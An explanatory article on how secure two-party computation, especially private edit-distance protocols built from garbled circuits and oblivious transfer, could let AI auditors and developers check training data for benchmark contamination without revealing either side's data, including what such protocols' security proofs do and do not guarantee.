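# Comparing private AI data with secure two-party computation: what edit-distance protocols guarantee and where they fail

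## What developers and auditors want to compare, and why neither will show its data

Secure two-party computation is a branch of cryptography whose protocols let two parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs without showing the inputs to each other. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the founding example in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other how much he owns. If both trusted the same accountant, each could tell her his wealth and she would name the richer man. Yao showed that they can get the same answer without an accountant by exchanging encrypted messages according to fixed rules. At the end, both know who is richer and have learned nothing else.

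Cryptographers have since built protocols for many other functions. One family counts how many edits separate two private strings. Two hospitals could use such a protocol to learn how closely two patients' genomes match without showing each other the sequences. AI developers and auditors have a similar problem. They have good reasons to compare the large collections of text they hold, but also to keep them private.

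### Three comparisons

Task 1 is an audit for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The auditor holds a secret test and the developer holds the training text. If the auditor sends its questions, the developer can train on them, and even a well-meaning developer may log them and later include the logs in a training set. Either would make the test unreliable for future use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that some tests are also dangerous to circulate, such as those with questions on cybersecurity and other matters of national security. If the developer sends its training text instead, it gives away something expensive to assemble, and perhaps personal data that privacy law forbids it to share. The same paper adds that some owners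 may "use opacity to defend themselves from copyright liability". A developer with that motive has a reason to cheat in an audit as well as to refuse one.

In task 2, two developers measure how much their training data overlap. A developer might want the figure before it buys or pools data, or to judge whether two models that agree with each other learned from the same pages. Each side risks losing a trade secret to a direct competitor. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes developers searching for good data "particularly from sources their competitors are not using". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a judge refused the injunction in March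 2026, and that the appeal court, which heard xAI's case on November 18, had not ruled by November 28. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. As a litigant it has every reason to exaggerate, and the state's lawyers reply that it has not identified one specific secret it would have to publish. But if xAI is right, sharing even an overlap figure alone may do harm.

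Task 3 covers comparisons that involve a model's behaviour, such as when two parties want to compare what their models write. OpenAI had reason to do this in 2025, when it said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models by querying them on a large scale and training a new model on their answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this under model theft. To make the comparison, each side would have to expose a store of outputs, which may contain users' conversations and which a rival could use for distillation.

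The other form of task 3 is scoring a model on a secret test. The evaluator holds the questions and answers, and the developer holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model. The UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic ran a trial of this with the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the partners put the model and test together inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, so that neither side saw the other's asset. The run took under two hours. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked a real secret.

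### What contamination does to a score

A model trained on the test questions can score well by remembering them. To measure this effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, into the web text used for training. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. The gain vanished, however many copies had been used, when the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions.

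One copy of MATH is about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. So 100 copies made up roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. A frontier developer is unlikely to reach such shares by accident, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their thresholds may change at larger scales.

Their second measurement, the loss on the test, should worry an auditor more. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct solution text. A single copy lowered it long before the score moved, and pushed almost all the models below the lowest loss that, on the researchers' extrapolation, clean training could reach with unlimited computing power.

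Larger public models show contamination outside the laboratory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are models not yet tuned to follow instructions. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions, and preserved a typo ("examble") from the original.

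The researchers then counted every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 16.6-point drop is an imprecise measure of inflation, because it might have solved some of those problems unaided and the probe misses anything it memorised but didn't recite. Still, such a large change in rank makes the original ranking unreliable.

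The probe involves entering test items into the model. With HumanEval, this reveals no secrets, because anyone can download the test. But if the test is secret and the model runs only on its developer's machines, the auditor would be giving the developer the items it wants to protect.

Many developers check their own training data for overlap with benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan of all the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks. Matches turned up in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, and the developers removed those that involved the 18 benchmarks they report. Developers can't run this check against a test kept secret from them, and outsiders have to take the result on trust.

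Such trust can fail even when no one lies. The makers of Olmo 3, a model with published training data, had filtered that data against benchmarks in the usual way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) still found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could search the training data only because it was public.

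Spiesberger and colleagues mainly looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming test. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also trained models on reworded versions of items from MuSR, a reasoning test, at the rate they estimated for real training data (about 4 items in 10,000). Scores on *other* MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

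This result is compatible with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on reworded problems, because the two experiments ran in opposite directions. Schaeffer's group trained tiny models on exact copies and tested them on rewordings. Spiesberger's group took far larger models that could already reason a little, trained them on rewordings with worked reasoning attached, and tested them on the originals. Together, the results suggest that auditors who look only for exact copies will miss contamination that matters.

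Keeping a test secret is the obvious defence against contamination, because public tests become less reliable over time. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) called the set "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement. But secrecy also makes it harder to compare a test with a developer's training data.

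### What each side must hide and must know

Bucknall and colleagues define this standoff as follows. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, let P<sub>E</sub> be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P<sub>M</sub> overlaps with R<sub>E</sub> or P<sub>E</sub> overlaps with R<sub>M</sub>. If both pairs overlap, the parties have a *mutual* privacy problem.

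The owner's private information includes the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact version, and safeguard details. The evaluator needs some of nearly all of these. Training data are among the most contentious, since an evaluator who can't inspect them has trouble telling whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something close to it in training. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, sort evaluators' access into three levels and place the full training data at the deepest, alongside the weights. Developers have some reason to be cautious about granting that level of access, because after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

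The evaluator hides its test items and sometimes its methods, but this conflicts less directly with what the owner needs. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling secrets carefully, and has no real need to read the test. However, the owner ordinarily gets that assurance by watching the evaluator, which exposes the test. A technique that gave the same assurance without watching would remove this half of the problem.

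Outside evaluators usually bear the risk of exposing their data, because they send their questions to a model on the developer's own servers and rely on a promise that nobody will keep the questions. To avoid that risk, the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. Evaluators have little leverage to ask for better terms, because most evaluations are voluntary and the developer can decline.

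Task 1 gives little reason to let the developer look at the auditor's data, because checking whether two collections share text doesn't require the developer's insight into its model. Whether that insight justifies letting the developer look is more arguable in an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access, and that some wasted effort is acceptable in exchange for independence.

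### Doing without the intermediary

One remedy that Bucknall and colleagues propose is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Cryptographers call this a trusted third party, and the accountant in the millionaires' example is one. This remedy requires no new technology, but both sides must trust the intermediary and accept having both secrets in one place, and the developer must give up some control. Secure two-party computation replaces the intermediary with a protocol, which cryptographers judge by how closely it matches what an incorruptible intermediary would have done. In its ordinary form, it hides the inputs but not the function, which both parties must agree on beforehand, so an evaluator can hide its questions but not its method.

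How well the protocol can replace the intermediary depends on how the parties behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. A covert party will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Turning GATTACA into GCTACA takes two edits, substituting C for the first A and deleting one T, so the distance is 2.

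Edit distance is a good test case for AI data because its definition is unambiguous. Cryptographers have also worked on private protocols for it for more than twenty years, which provides performance measurements and known failures to learn from. Much of that work was intended for genomes, which are at least as sensitive as training sets because a genome identifies its owner, reveals information about the owner's relatives, and can't be changed after a leak.

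Edit distance also tolerates small changes, which helps in finding near-duplicates. The same ERNIE model that reproduced 96% of HumanEval reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, a later edition of the same problems, when a match required the exact problem text and the exact reference solution. Small differences between the two editions probably explain most of that gap, and their edit distance would have been small. Edit distance would be much less useful for finding the semantic duplicates in Olmo's data, which share a task with the test item but hardly any of its characters.

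Carrying the method over from genomes to AI audits rests on six premises:

1. The parties can write the comparison they care about as an exact function of their two inputs.
2. The protocol reveals the value of that function and nothing else about either input.
3. Both parties behave as the protocol's security model assumes, whether that model is honest-but-curious, covert or malicious.
4. Both parties feed in their real data and do not practise input substitution, which means giving the protocol something else.
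5. The value itself is harmless, so that output leakage, meaning what someone can infer about a private input from the agreed result, stays within what both sides can accept.
6. The cost in computing time and network traffic is bearable for inputs as large as the ones the parties hold.

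## What "reveals nothing beyond the result" means

During an edit-distance protocol, each party receives many messages that depend on the other side's string. To show that these messages reveal only the distance, cryptographers need a definition of "reveal" that counts only what the protocol adds to a party's knowledge. The definition can't require that the auditor know nothing about the developer's text after the run, because the auditor already knew some facts before it, such as that much of the text is in English. Lindell (2017) makes the same point about encryption in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs: an eavesdropper who already knew that a message was in English hasn't broken the cipher. Cryptographers define what the protocol adds by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement that is secure by construction.

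### The ideal functionality

The imaginary arrangement uses the accountant from the millionaires' example, a trusted party who takes both inputs and returns only the agreed result. Cryptographers call her the ideal functionality. For edit distance, the auditor gives her a string x and the developer gives her a string y. She works out the distance and tells them both only that number. If x is GATTACA and y is GCTACA, she tells them 2.

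The auditor can still draw conclusions about y, but only from its own string, the number 2 and whatever it knew beforehand. Jha, Kruger and Shmatikov aimed for the same standard in *Towards Practical Privacy for Genomic Computation*, which presents an early working protocol for edit distance.

### The view and the simulator

With no accountant, the parties exchange messages. A party's *view* is everything it has in hand at the end: its input, the random numbers it drew, and each message it received. For the auditor, this is

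view(x, y) = (x, r, m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>t</sub>),

where r is its randomness and m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>t</sub> are the developer's messages. Anything the auditor works out from the run, then or years later, it works out from this record.

A *simulator* is an algorithm S that produces a fake view. It receives x and the result f(x, y), but it never receives y or any message from the developer. The protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious auditor if some efficient S satisfies

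S(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y) for all x and y.

For any two strings, the simulator S can generate, from only the auditor's string and the distance, a record of the run that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. A second simulator must do the same for the developer, using only the developer's string y and the distance.

The sign ≈ means "is computationally indistinguishable from". For any test D that runs in feasible (polynomial) time and outputs 1 for "genuine" or 0 for "fake", the probability of outputting 1 differs between the real and fake views by at most μ(k). The security parameter k is roughly the length of the keys, and μ is a negligible function, one that eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every polynomial p. Longer keys therefore very quickly reduce D's ability to tell the two views apart.

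If the auditor can make a convincing fake view from only x and the distance, it learns nothing more from the real one. Suppose the auditor had a program that read the real view and guessed whether the developer's text contained a certain sentence. The auditor could run the same program on a fake view. The guesses would have to be about as accurate, because if they were noticeably worse, the program could be used to tell fake views from real ones, which the definition rules out. The developer's messages therefore gave the auditor no meaningful help in guessing, beyond what it could work out from x and the distance.

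Leaking a single bit is enough to make simulation impossible. For example, a protocol might tell the auditor the distance and also whether the two strings have the same second letter. If the auditor holds GATTACA, the developer might hold GCTACA or GATACC, which are both six letters long and two edits away. S receives the same input in either case, so it must report "same letter" with the same probability, p, in both. In a real run, the report is never "same letter" for GCTACA and always "same letter" for GATACC. The simulated probability is therefore off by p for GCTACA and by 1 − p for GATACC, and at least one of these errors is 50% or more. No simulator exists, so the protocol fails.

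The definition requires correctness as well as privacy, because a protocol that sends no messages and always outputs 7 is perfectly private. Correctness means that two honest parties get the right answer except with negligible probability. For a function whose inputs determine its output, such as edit distance, correctness and the two simulators are sufficient.

Functions that involve chance need a stricter definition. Lindell's example is a function that gives each party its own random sample from their combined lists. A bad protocol could draw one sample and send it to both. Each view on its own would look right, yet each party would know the other's sample. In a spot-check audit, the developer would then know which documents the auditor was about to examine. To exclude such protocols, the full definition compares each view *together with* both parties' outputs.

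### A simulator at work

Lindell works through a complete proof for oblivious transfer, a sub-protocol on which many larger ones depend. A sender holds two bits, b<sub>0</sub> and b<sub>1</sub>. A receiver gets the one it chooses, and the sender does not learn which. The protocol has four steps:

1. The sender picks a function g that shuffles a large set of values. Anyone can compute g, but reversing it requires a secret key, which the sender keeps. It sends g to the receiver.
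2. The receiver draws a random value and applies g to it. This goes in the position of the bit it wants. For the other position, it draws a value directly, so it doesn't know what g would turn into that value. It sends both.
3. The sender reverses both values with its key. From each answer it computes one bit that is hard to guess without the answer, and uses that bit to mask b<sub>0</sub> or b<sub>1</sub>. It sends the two masked bits.
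4. The receiver can compute the mask for the bit it wants, because it knows the value it started from. It cannot compute the other mask.

The sender receives only the pair of values from step 2. Because g shuffles the set, applying it to a random value gives another random value. The sender's simulator can therefore just draw two random values. The simulated pair has almost the same distribution as the real pair, so even unlimited computing power would not help the sender find out the receiver's choice.

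The receiver's simulator gets the receiver's choice and the chosen bit. It makes its own g, masks the chosen bit correctly and puts a 0 in place of the unknown bit. The simulated view has the same distribution as a real one if the unknown bit was 0, but differs in one masked bit if it was 1. A test could detect that difference only by guessing the mask better than chance, so the receiver's ignorance of the other bit depends on the assumption that g is hard to reverse.

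This proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol. If the receiver cheats in step 2 by applying g to a random value for *both* positions, it can remove both masks and read both bits. The sender sees two random values either way, so it cannot detect the cheating. Lindell thinks honest-but-curious security can suffice for parties who essentially trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their input turns up elsewhere. Two hospitals may fit that description, but a developer whose test score is at stake has a motive to cheat.

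### The definition for parties that cheat

Against a malicious party, a simulator cannot simply start from x and f(x, y), because the party may never have used x. The stronger definition therefore compares two whole worlds. In the real world, an attacker A controls one party and sends whatever messages it likes, while the honest party follows the protocol. In the ideal world, an attacker S controls the same party, but both sides deal only with the accountant. The protocol is secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that

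ideal<sub>S</sub>(x, y) ≈ real<sub>A</sub>(x, y),

where each side of the formula stands for a pair: what the honest party outputs and what the attacker outputs. Whatever an attacker achieves against the protocol, it could also have achieved against the accountant.

The pair includes the attacker's output to cover privacy, since anything the attacker learns can appear there. It includes the honest party's output to cover correctness. If a cheating developer could make the auditor see a distance of 400 when the true distance between the submitted strings was 3, the auditor's output would differ between the two worlds.

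In proofs of this kind, the simulator must produce convincing messages and also extract the string the attacker is effectively using from the attacker's behaviour. It then gives that string to the accountant and makes its messages agree with her answer. A protocol with such a proof therefore commits a cheating party to a specific input, chosen without seeing the other party's input. Lindell illustrates this with a sealed auction, where a bidder should not be able to bid exactly one dollar more than a rival whose bid it can't see. Likewise, a developer cannot use the protocol run to tailor its text to the auditor's secret questions.

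### What the accountant cannot prevent

The ideal world is more permissive than the word "ideal" suggests. Lindell sets it out as a sequence:

1. The honest party sends the accountant its real input. The attacker sends any string of the expected length, or refuses to take part.
2. The accountant computes the function on what she received, and gives the attacker its result first.
3. The attacker tells her to continue or to stop. If it says stop, the honest party learns only that the other side quit.
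4. The attacker draws any conclusions it can from its input, its prior knowledge and the result.

So a developer can remove every contaminated document and submit the rest. The accountant will then compute the correct result for incomplete data, and so will a protocol with a valid security proof.

The ideal world allows a party to stop early because real protocols can't prevent it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot, in general, guarantee that both get the result or neither does. A developer could see an embarrassing result, drop the connection before the auditor gets it, and blame the network. One remedy is to agree on a function that gives the result only to the auditor. The developer can still quit, but must decide without seeing the result. The developer must also trust the auditor to report the result accurately.

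The result can also reveal a good deal about the input, even when the protocol reveals nothing else. Suppose the auditor holds GATTACA and knows that the developer's string is also seven letters of DNA. There are 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, possibilities. If the distance is 1, the developer's string differs by exactly one substitution, which leaves 7 × 3 = 21 possibilities. If the distance is 0, the auditor knows the whole string.

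The extreme case is the function f(x, y) = y, which gives the auditor the developer's input. A secure protocol for it has one step, in which the developer sends y. The auditor's view consists of x, the auditor's randomness and y. The simulator receives x and f(x, y) = y, so it can produce a perfect fake view. This protocol also meets the malicious definition, since a cheating developer can only send a different string, which it could also send to the accountant.

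Nobody would agree to that function by mistake, but a less obvious function can have the same effect. For example, an auditor who wants to show the developer which documents to remove might agree to a function that gives the developer every matching passage. If the training data contained the whole test, a provably secure protocol would then give the developer the whole test. The developer already had the text, but may not have known that it was a test. The security proof shows that the protocol reveals nothing beyond the function's result, but the parties have to judge for themselves whether that result is safe to reveal.

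### Length is normally public

Both definitions assume that the parties know the lengths of each other's inputs. Lindell notes that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable because encryption always leaks length to some extent. The usual edit-distance algorithm, for example, fills in a table that has a cell for each pair of letters, one from each string. In one of the protocols that Jha and colleagues built, the parties run a small secure computation for each pair, so each party can work out the length of the other's string by counting the computations.

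For two genes this hardly matters, but a developer may not want a competitor to know how many tokens its training set contains.

The standard way to hide the strings' lengths is to agree on a maximum length, N, and pad both strings with blanks to reach it, so that the amount of computation depends only on N. But padding two 1,000-character strings to 10,000 characters makes the table 100 times larger. A compromise that takes less computation is to pad each string to the next power of two. Each length then less than doubles and the table grows less than fourfold, while the other party learns the length only to within a factor of two.

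Careless padding also changes the answer. GATTACA and ATTACA are one deletion apart. Padding the shorter string to seven characters, as ATTACA$, raises the distance to 2, because turning GATTACA into ATTACA$ requires deleting the G and inserting the $. The protocol must instead take the true lengths as additional private inputs and select the table cell for those lengths without revealing which cell it is.

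Even with correct padding, the distance reveals information about the other string's length. Each insertion or deletion changes a string's length by one, and a substitution leaves it unchanged, so the distance is at least the difference between the two lengths. An auditor with a 1,000-character string who gets a distance of 30 knows that the other string has between 970 and 1,030 characters. A malicious party can learn the exact length by submitting only blanks, because the distance from an empty string to any other string is the other string's length.

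### Many runs, and runs side by side

An audit would rarely consist of one comparison. An auditor with 500 test questions might run the protocol 500 times, or thousands of times to compare each question with many documents. A protocol that meets either definition stays secure when repeated, as long as each run ends before the next begins, which Lindell calls sequential composition. Sequential composition also lets designers prove a large protocol secure in stages. They first assume that an accountant performs each oblivious transfer, then replace her with a real sub-protocol that has its own security proof.

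Sequential composition guarantees that 500 runs reveal no more than 500 answers from the accountant would. It doesn't limit how much those answers reveal together, and a party that changes its string between runs can sometimes reconstruct the other side's string from the distances alone.

Runs that overlap in time are harder to protect. A developer might deal with several auditors at once, on computers that are also running other protocols, and an attacker could carry messages from one run into another. The definitions above don't cover this. The most popular one that does is *universal composability*, which adds an outside program, the environment, that chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if no environment can distinguish it from the accountant. For a large class of functions, two parties can't meet this standard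 without some prior setup. They can meet it for any function if they share a *common reference string*, a public string that a trusted source generated correctly. In one oblivious transfer that Lindell describes, a receiver who had secretly generated the string could read both of the sender's items. The parties therefore still have to trust a third party to generate the string, although it never sees their data.

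### How long the guarantee lasts

The definitions only exclude tests that run in a feasible amount of time, so a security proof usually shows that the protocol reveals nothing beyond the result if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Two-party protocols for edit distance can't avoid such conditions, because even with one-letter strings, finding the distance can amount to computing a logical OR, and no two-party protocol for OR gives both sides unconditional privacy.

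If the problem later turns out to be easy, the protection fails for past runs as well as new ones. In the oblivious transfer above, a receiver who had stored its view and later learned to reverse g could unmask the bit it didn't choose. An attacker must intercept ordinary internet traffic before doing this to it, but a party to a two-party protocol already has every message it received, even if the line between the two is encrypted. The two sides can promise to delete their records, but neither can check that the other has done so.

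This risk became more concrete in the first week of December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said that the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier guidance already specified the same larger alternatives. Oblivious transfers often run on curves of that size, so anyone planning an audit now should choose post-quantum replacements and assume that records of older runs may become readable.

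How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. An auditor needs its questions to stay private only until it retires the test, perhaps in a few years. Personal information in a training set may need protection for a lifetime, and a genome for longer, since the owner's children inherit part of it.

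## How two parties compute an edit distance without showing their strings

Suppose an auditor holds the string ATCGA and a developer holds TCGTC. The strings differ at every position, but three edits turn the auditor's into the developer's: deleting the first A, changing the last A to T, and adding a C at the end. Anyone with both strings could compute the distance, 3, with a short program that fills in a table. Secure protocols for edit distance fill in the same table, but hide every entry except the last from both parties.

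### The table

Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of the auditor's string and the first j letters of the developer's. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other entry depends on three neighbours:

D(i, j) = min{ above + 1, left + 1, diagonal + t(i, j) },

where "above" is D(i−1, j), "left" is D(i, j−1), "diagonal" is D(i−1, j−1), and t(i, j) is 0 if the auditor's ith letter equals the developer's jth letter and 1 if it doesn't. The three options are to delete the auditor's letter, to insert the developer's letter, or to pair the two letters, which costs a substitution if they differ. Gao, Palanikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SecurED*, give the completed table for this pair. Here i runs down the side and j along the top:

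| | 0 | 1: T | 2: C | 3: G | 4: T | 5: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **1: A** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **2: T** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **3: C** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **4: G** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5: A** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the table for ATCG and TCG, the bottom right entry is in the row for G and the column for G. The entries above it and to its left are both 2, so those routes give 3. The diagonal neighbour is 1 and the letters match, so that route gives 1. The entry is the smallest of these values, 1, which is the edit distance between the two strings.

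The parties can't simply fill in the table together, because it contains the distance between every pair of prefixes, as Atallah, Kerschbaum and Du (2003) point out in *Secure and Private Sequence Comparisons*. In this example, a developer who saw the whole table could work out nearly all of the auditor's string. The row for the auditor's first letter runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A single letter is j − 1 edits from a j-letter string that contains it and j edits from one that doesn't, so the auditor's first letter isn't in the developer's string. That rules out T, C and G and leaves A. Trying the four possible letters on each later row gives T, C and G for the next three and narrows the last letter to A or G.

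### One cell as a circuit

To hide the entries, the parties can first write the calculation as a logic circuit, which works on single bits. Each letter is encoded as two bits, with A as 00, C as 01, G as 10 and T as 11. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two input bits differ. The circuit for one cell compares the two letters by applying XOR to their first bits and to their second bits, then combining the results with an OR gate. The output, t(i, j), is 1 if the letters differ and 0 if they are equal.

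The rest of the cell computes a minimum. A direct translation of the formula uses three adders, one for each neighbour, but *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation Using Garbled Circuits* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2011) uses only one. Let x be the smaller of the entries above and to the left, and let y be the diagonal entry. The cell's value is the minimum of x + 1 and y + t. If x is smaller than y, then x + 1 is at most y, so the answer is x + 1. Otherwise, the answer is y + t. The circuit therefore picks the smaller of x and y and adds a single bit to it, which is 1 if it picked x and t if it picked y.

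### Garbling a gate

A garbled circuit is an encrypted form of a logic circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing intermediate values. Suppose that the developer prepares it and the auditor evaluates it. For the OR gate in the letter comparison, with input wires u and v and output wire w, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer draws two random keys for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one to stand for 1. Call them U<sub>0</sub> and U<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>0</sub> and V<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>0</sub> and W<sub>1</sub>.
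2. For each possible pair of inputs, the developer encrypts the key for the correct output, using both input keys. This produces four rows:

| u | v | u OR v | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | W<sub>0</sub>, locked with U<sub>0</sub> and V<sub>0</sub> |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | W<sub>1</sub>, locked with U<sub>0</sub> and V<sub>1</sub> |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | W<sub>1</sub>, locked with U<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>0</sub> |
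| 1 | 1 | 1 | W<sub>1</sub>, locked with U<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>1</sub> |

3. The developer shuffles the encrypted rows and sends only those to the auditor.
4. The auditor, who holds one key for u and one for v, tries them on the rows. They open exactly one, which contains a key for w. A fixed tag in each key, such as a run of zeros, shows the auditor which row has opened correctly.

In the first cell of the example, A (00) is compared with T (11). Both pairs of bits differ, so the auditor holds U<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>1</sub> and obtains W<sub>1</sub>. These are just random strings to the auditor, so it doesn't know that W<sub>1</sub> stands for 1 and hasn't learned that the letters differ. It can still use W<sub>1</sub> as an input key for the next gate.

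The developer can choose the keys so that XOR gates need no encrypted rows. It picks one secret string Δ for the whole circuit and, on every wire, makes the key for 1 equal to the key for 0 XOR Δ. For an XOR gate, it sets the output key for 0 to U<sub>0</sub> XOR V<sub>0</sub>. The auditor then gets the right output key by XORing the two keys it holds. If it holds U<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>1</sub>, for example, the two copies of Δ cancel and leave the key for 0, which is correct because 1 XOR 1 = 0. Cryptographers therefore call XOR gates free and measure a circuit by its number of non-free gates.

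### How the auditor gets its keys

Before it can open any row, the auditor needs keys that match both parties' letters. The developer can send the keys for its own bits, since the auditor can't tell which bits they stand for. Getting the keys for the auditor's bits is harder, because asking for "the key for 1" would reveal the bit to the developer, and receiving both keys would let the auditor open extra rows and try other strings.

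Oblivious transfer, the sub-protocol described in the previous section, solves both problems. For each of the auditor's input bits, the developer, as sender, offers the keys for 0 and 1, and the auditor, as receiver, uses its bit to choose one. ATCGA has ten bits, so the auditor needs ten transfers. This step is quick even for long strings, because the parties can use fast encryption to extend a small number of full transfers into as many as they like. Huang and colleagues started from 80, which took about 0.6 seconds, and each further transfer took about 15 millionths of a second.

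The auditor works through the table cell by cell, using the output keys of one cell as input keys for its neighbours. It learns the meaning of only the last cell's output keys, because the developer supplies a table that translates them into bits, from which the auditor reads the edit distance, 3.

Zhu and Huang (2022), in *Efficient and Precise Secure Generalized Edit Distance and Beyond*, show that their version of garbling reveals nothing beyond the distance by building a simulator that works without the real inputs. The simulator garbles the circuit normally and gives out the keys for an arbitrary input, then changes the final translation table so that the output translates to the true distance. An evaluator can't notice the change because it never holds both keys for any wire. The developer's view is easier to simulate because the developer receives only oblivious transfer messages,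 which have their own simulator. The proof assumes that the developer garbles the agreed circuit.

### What a cell costs

Huang and colleagues' circuit needs 5ℓ + σ non-free gates per cell, where ℓ is the number of bits in a table entry and σ is the number of bits in a character. Each of the two minimum circuits takes 2ℓ gates, the adder takes ℓ, the character comparison takes σ − 1, and choosing which bit to add takes one. The direct translation needs 7ℓ + σ − 1 gates per cell.

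For the five-letter strings, ℓ is 3 and σ is 2, so each cell needs 17 gates and the 25 cells need 425. For two 200-letter DNA strings, ℓ is 8, so each cell needs 42 gates and the table needs about 1.7 million. Huang and colleagues cut the number of gates by about a quarter by using fewer bits for cells near the start of the table, where the distances are small.

According to the formula, using eight-bit characters for ordinary text raises the number of gates per cell in the 200-letter case only from 42 to 48, or 14%. The measured time rose by 12%. The parties could also compare tokens instead of characters. A vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, so each cell would need slightly more gates. But an English token covers roughly four characters, so the table would have about a sixteenth as many cells. The parties would be computing a different function, however, because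 changing one letter can change a whole token or split it in two.

The number of cells is the product of the two lengths, so doubling both strings quadruples the work (or slightly more, since ℓ grows too). An ordinary program can often finish sooner by skipping cells that the letters make irrelevant. A secure protocol can't do this freely, because the other party could infer something about the letters from which cells were skipped. The parties have to fix the circuit before they know anything about each other's strings, and then evaluate all of it.

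### Twenty years of speed-ups

Atallah and colleagues had in mind a biotechnology company that, before negotiating a purchase, wants to know whether another firm owns a sequence close to one it needs. A developer thinking of buying training data is in a similar position. The Atallah protocol splits each table entry into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value, and each party holds one. It uses no garbled circuits. To find the larger of two entries, a<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>, the parties check whether a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub> exceeds b<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>. Each party can compute one side alone, so this is the millionaires' problem again. Before each comparison, the parties shuffle the candidates and re-randomise their shares under encryption, because the results would otherwise reveal the best path through the table.

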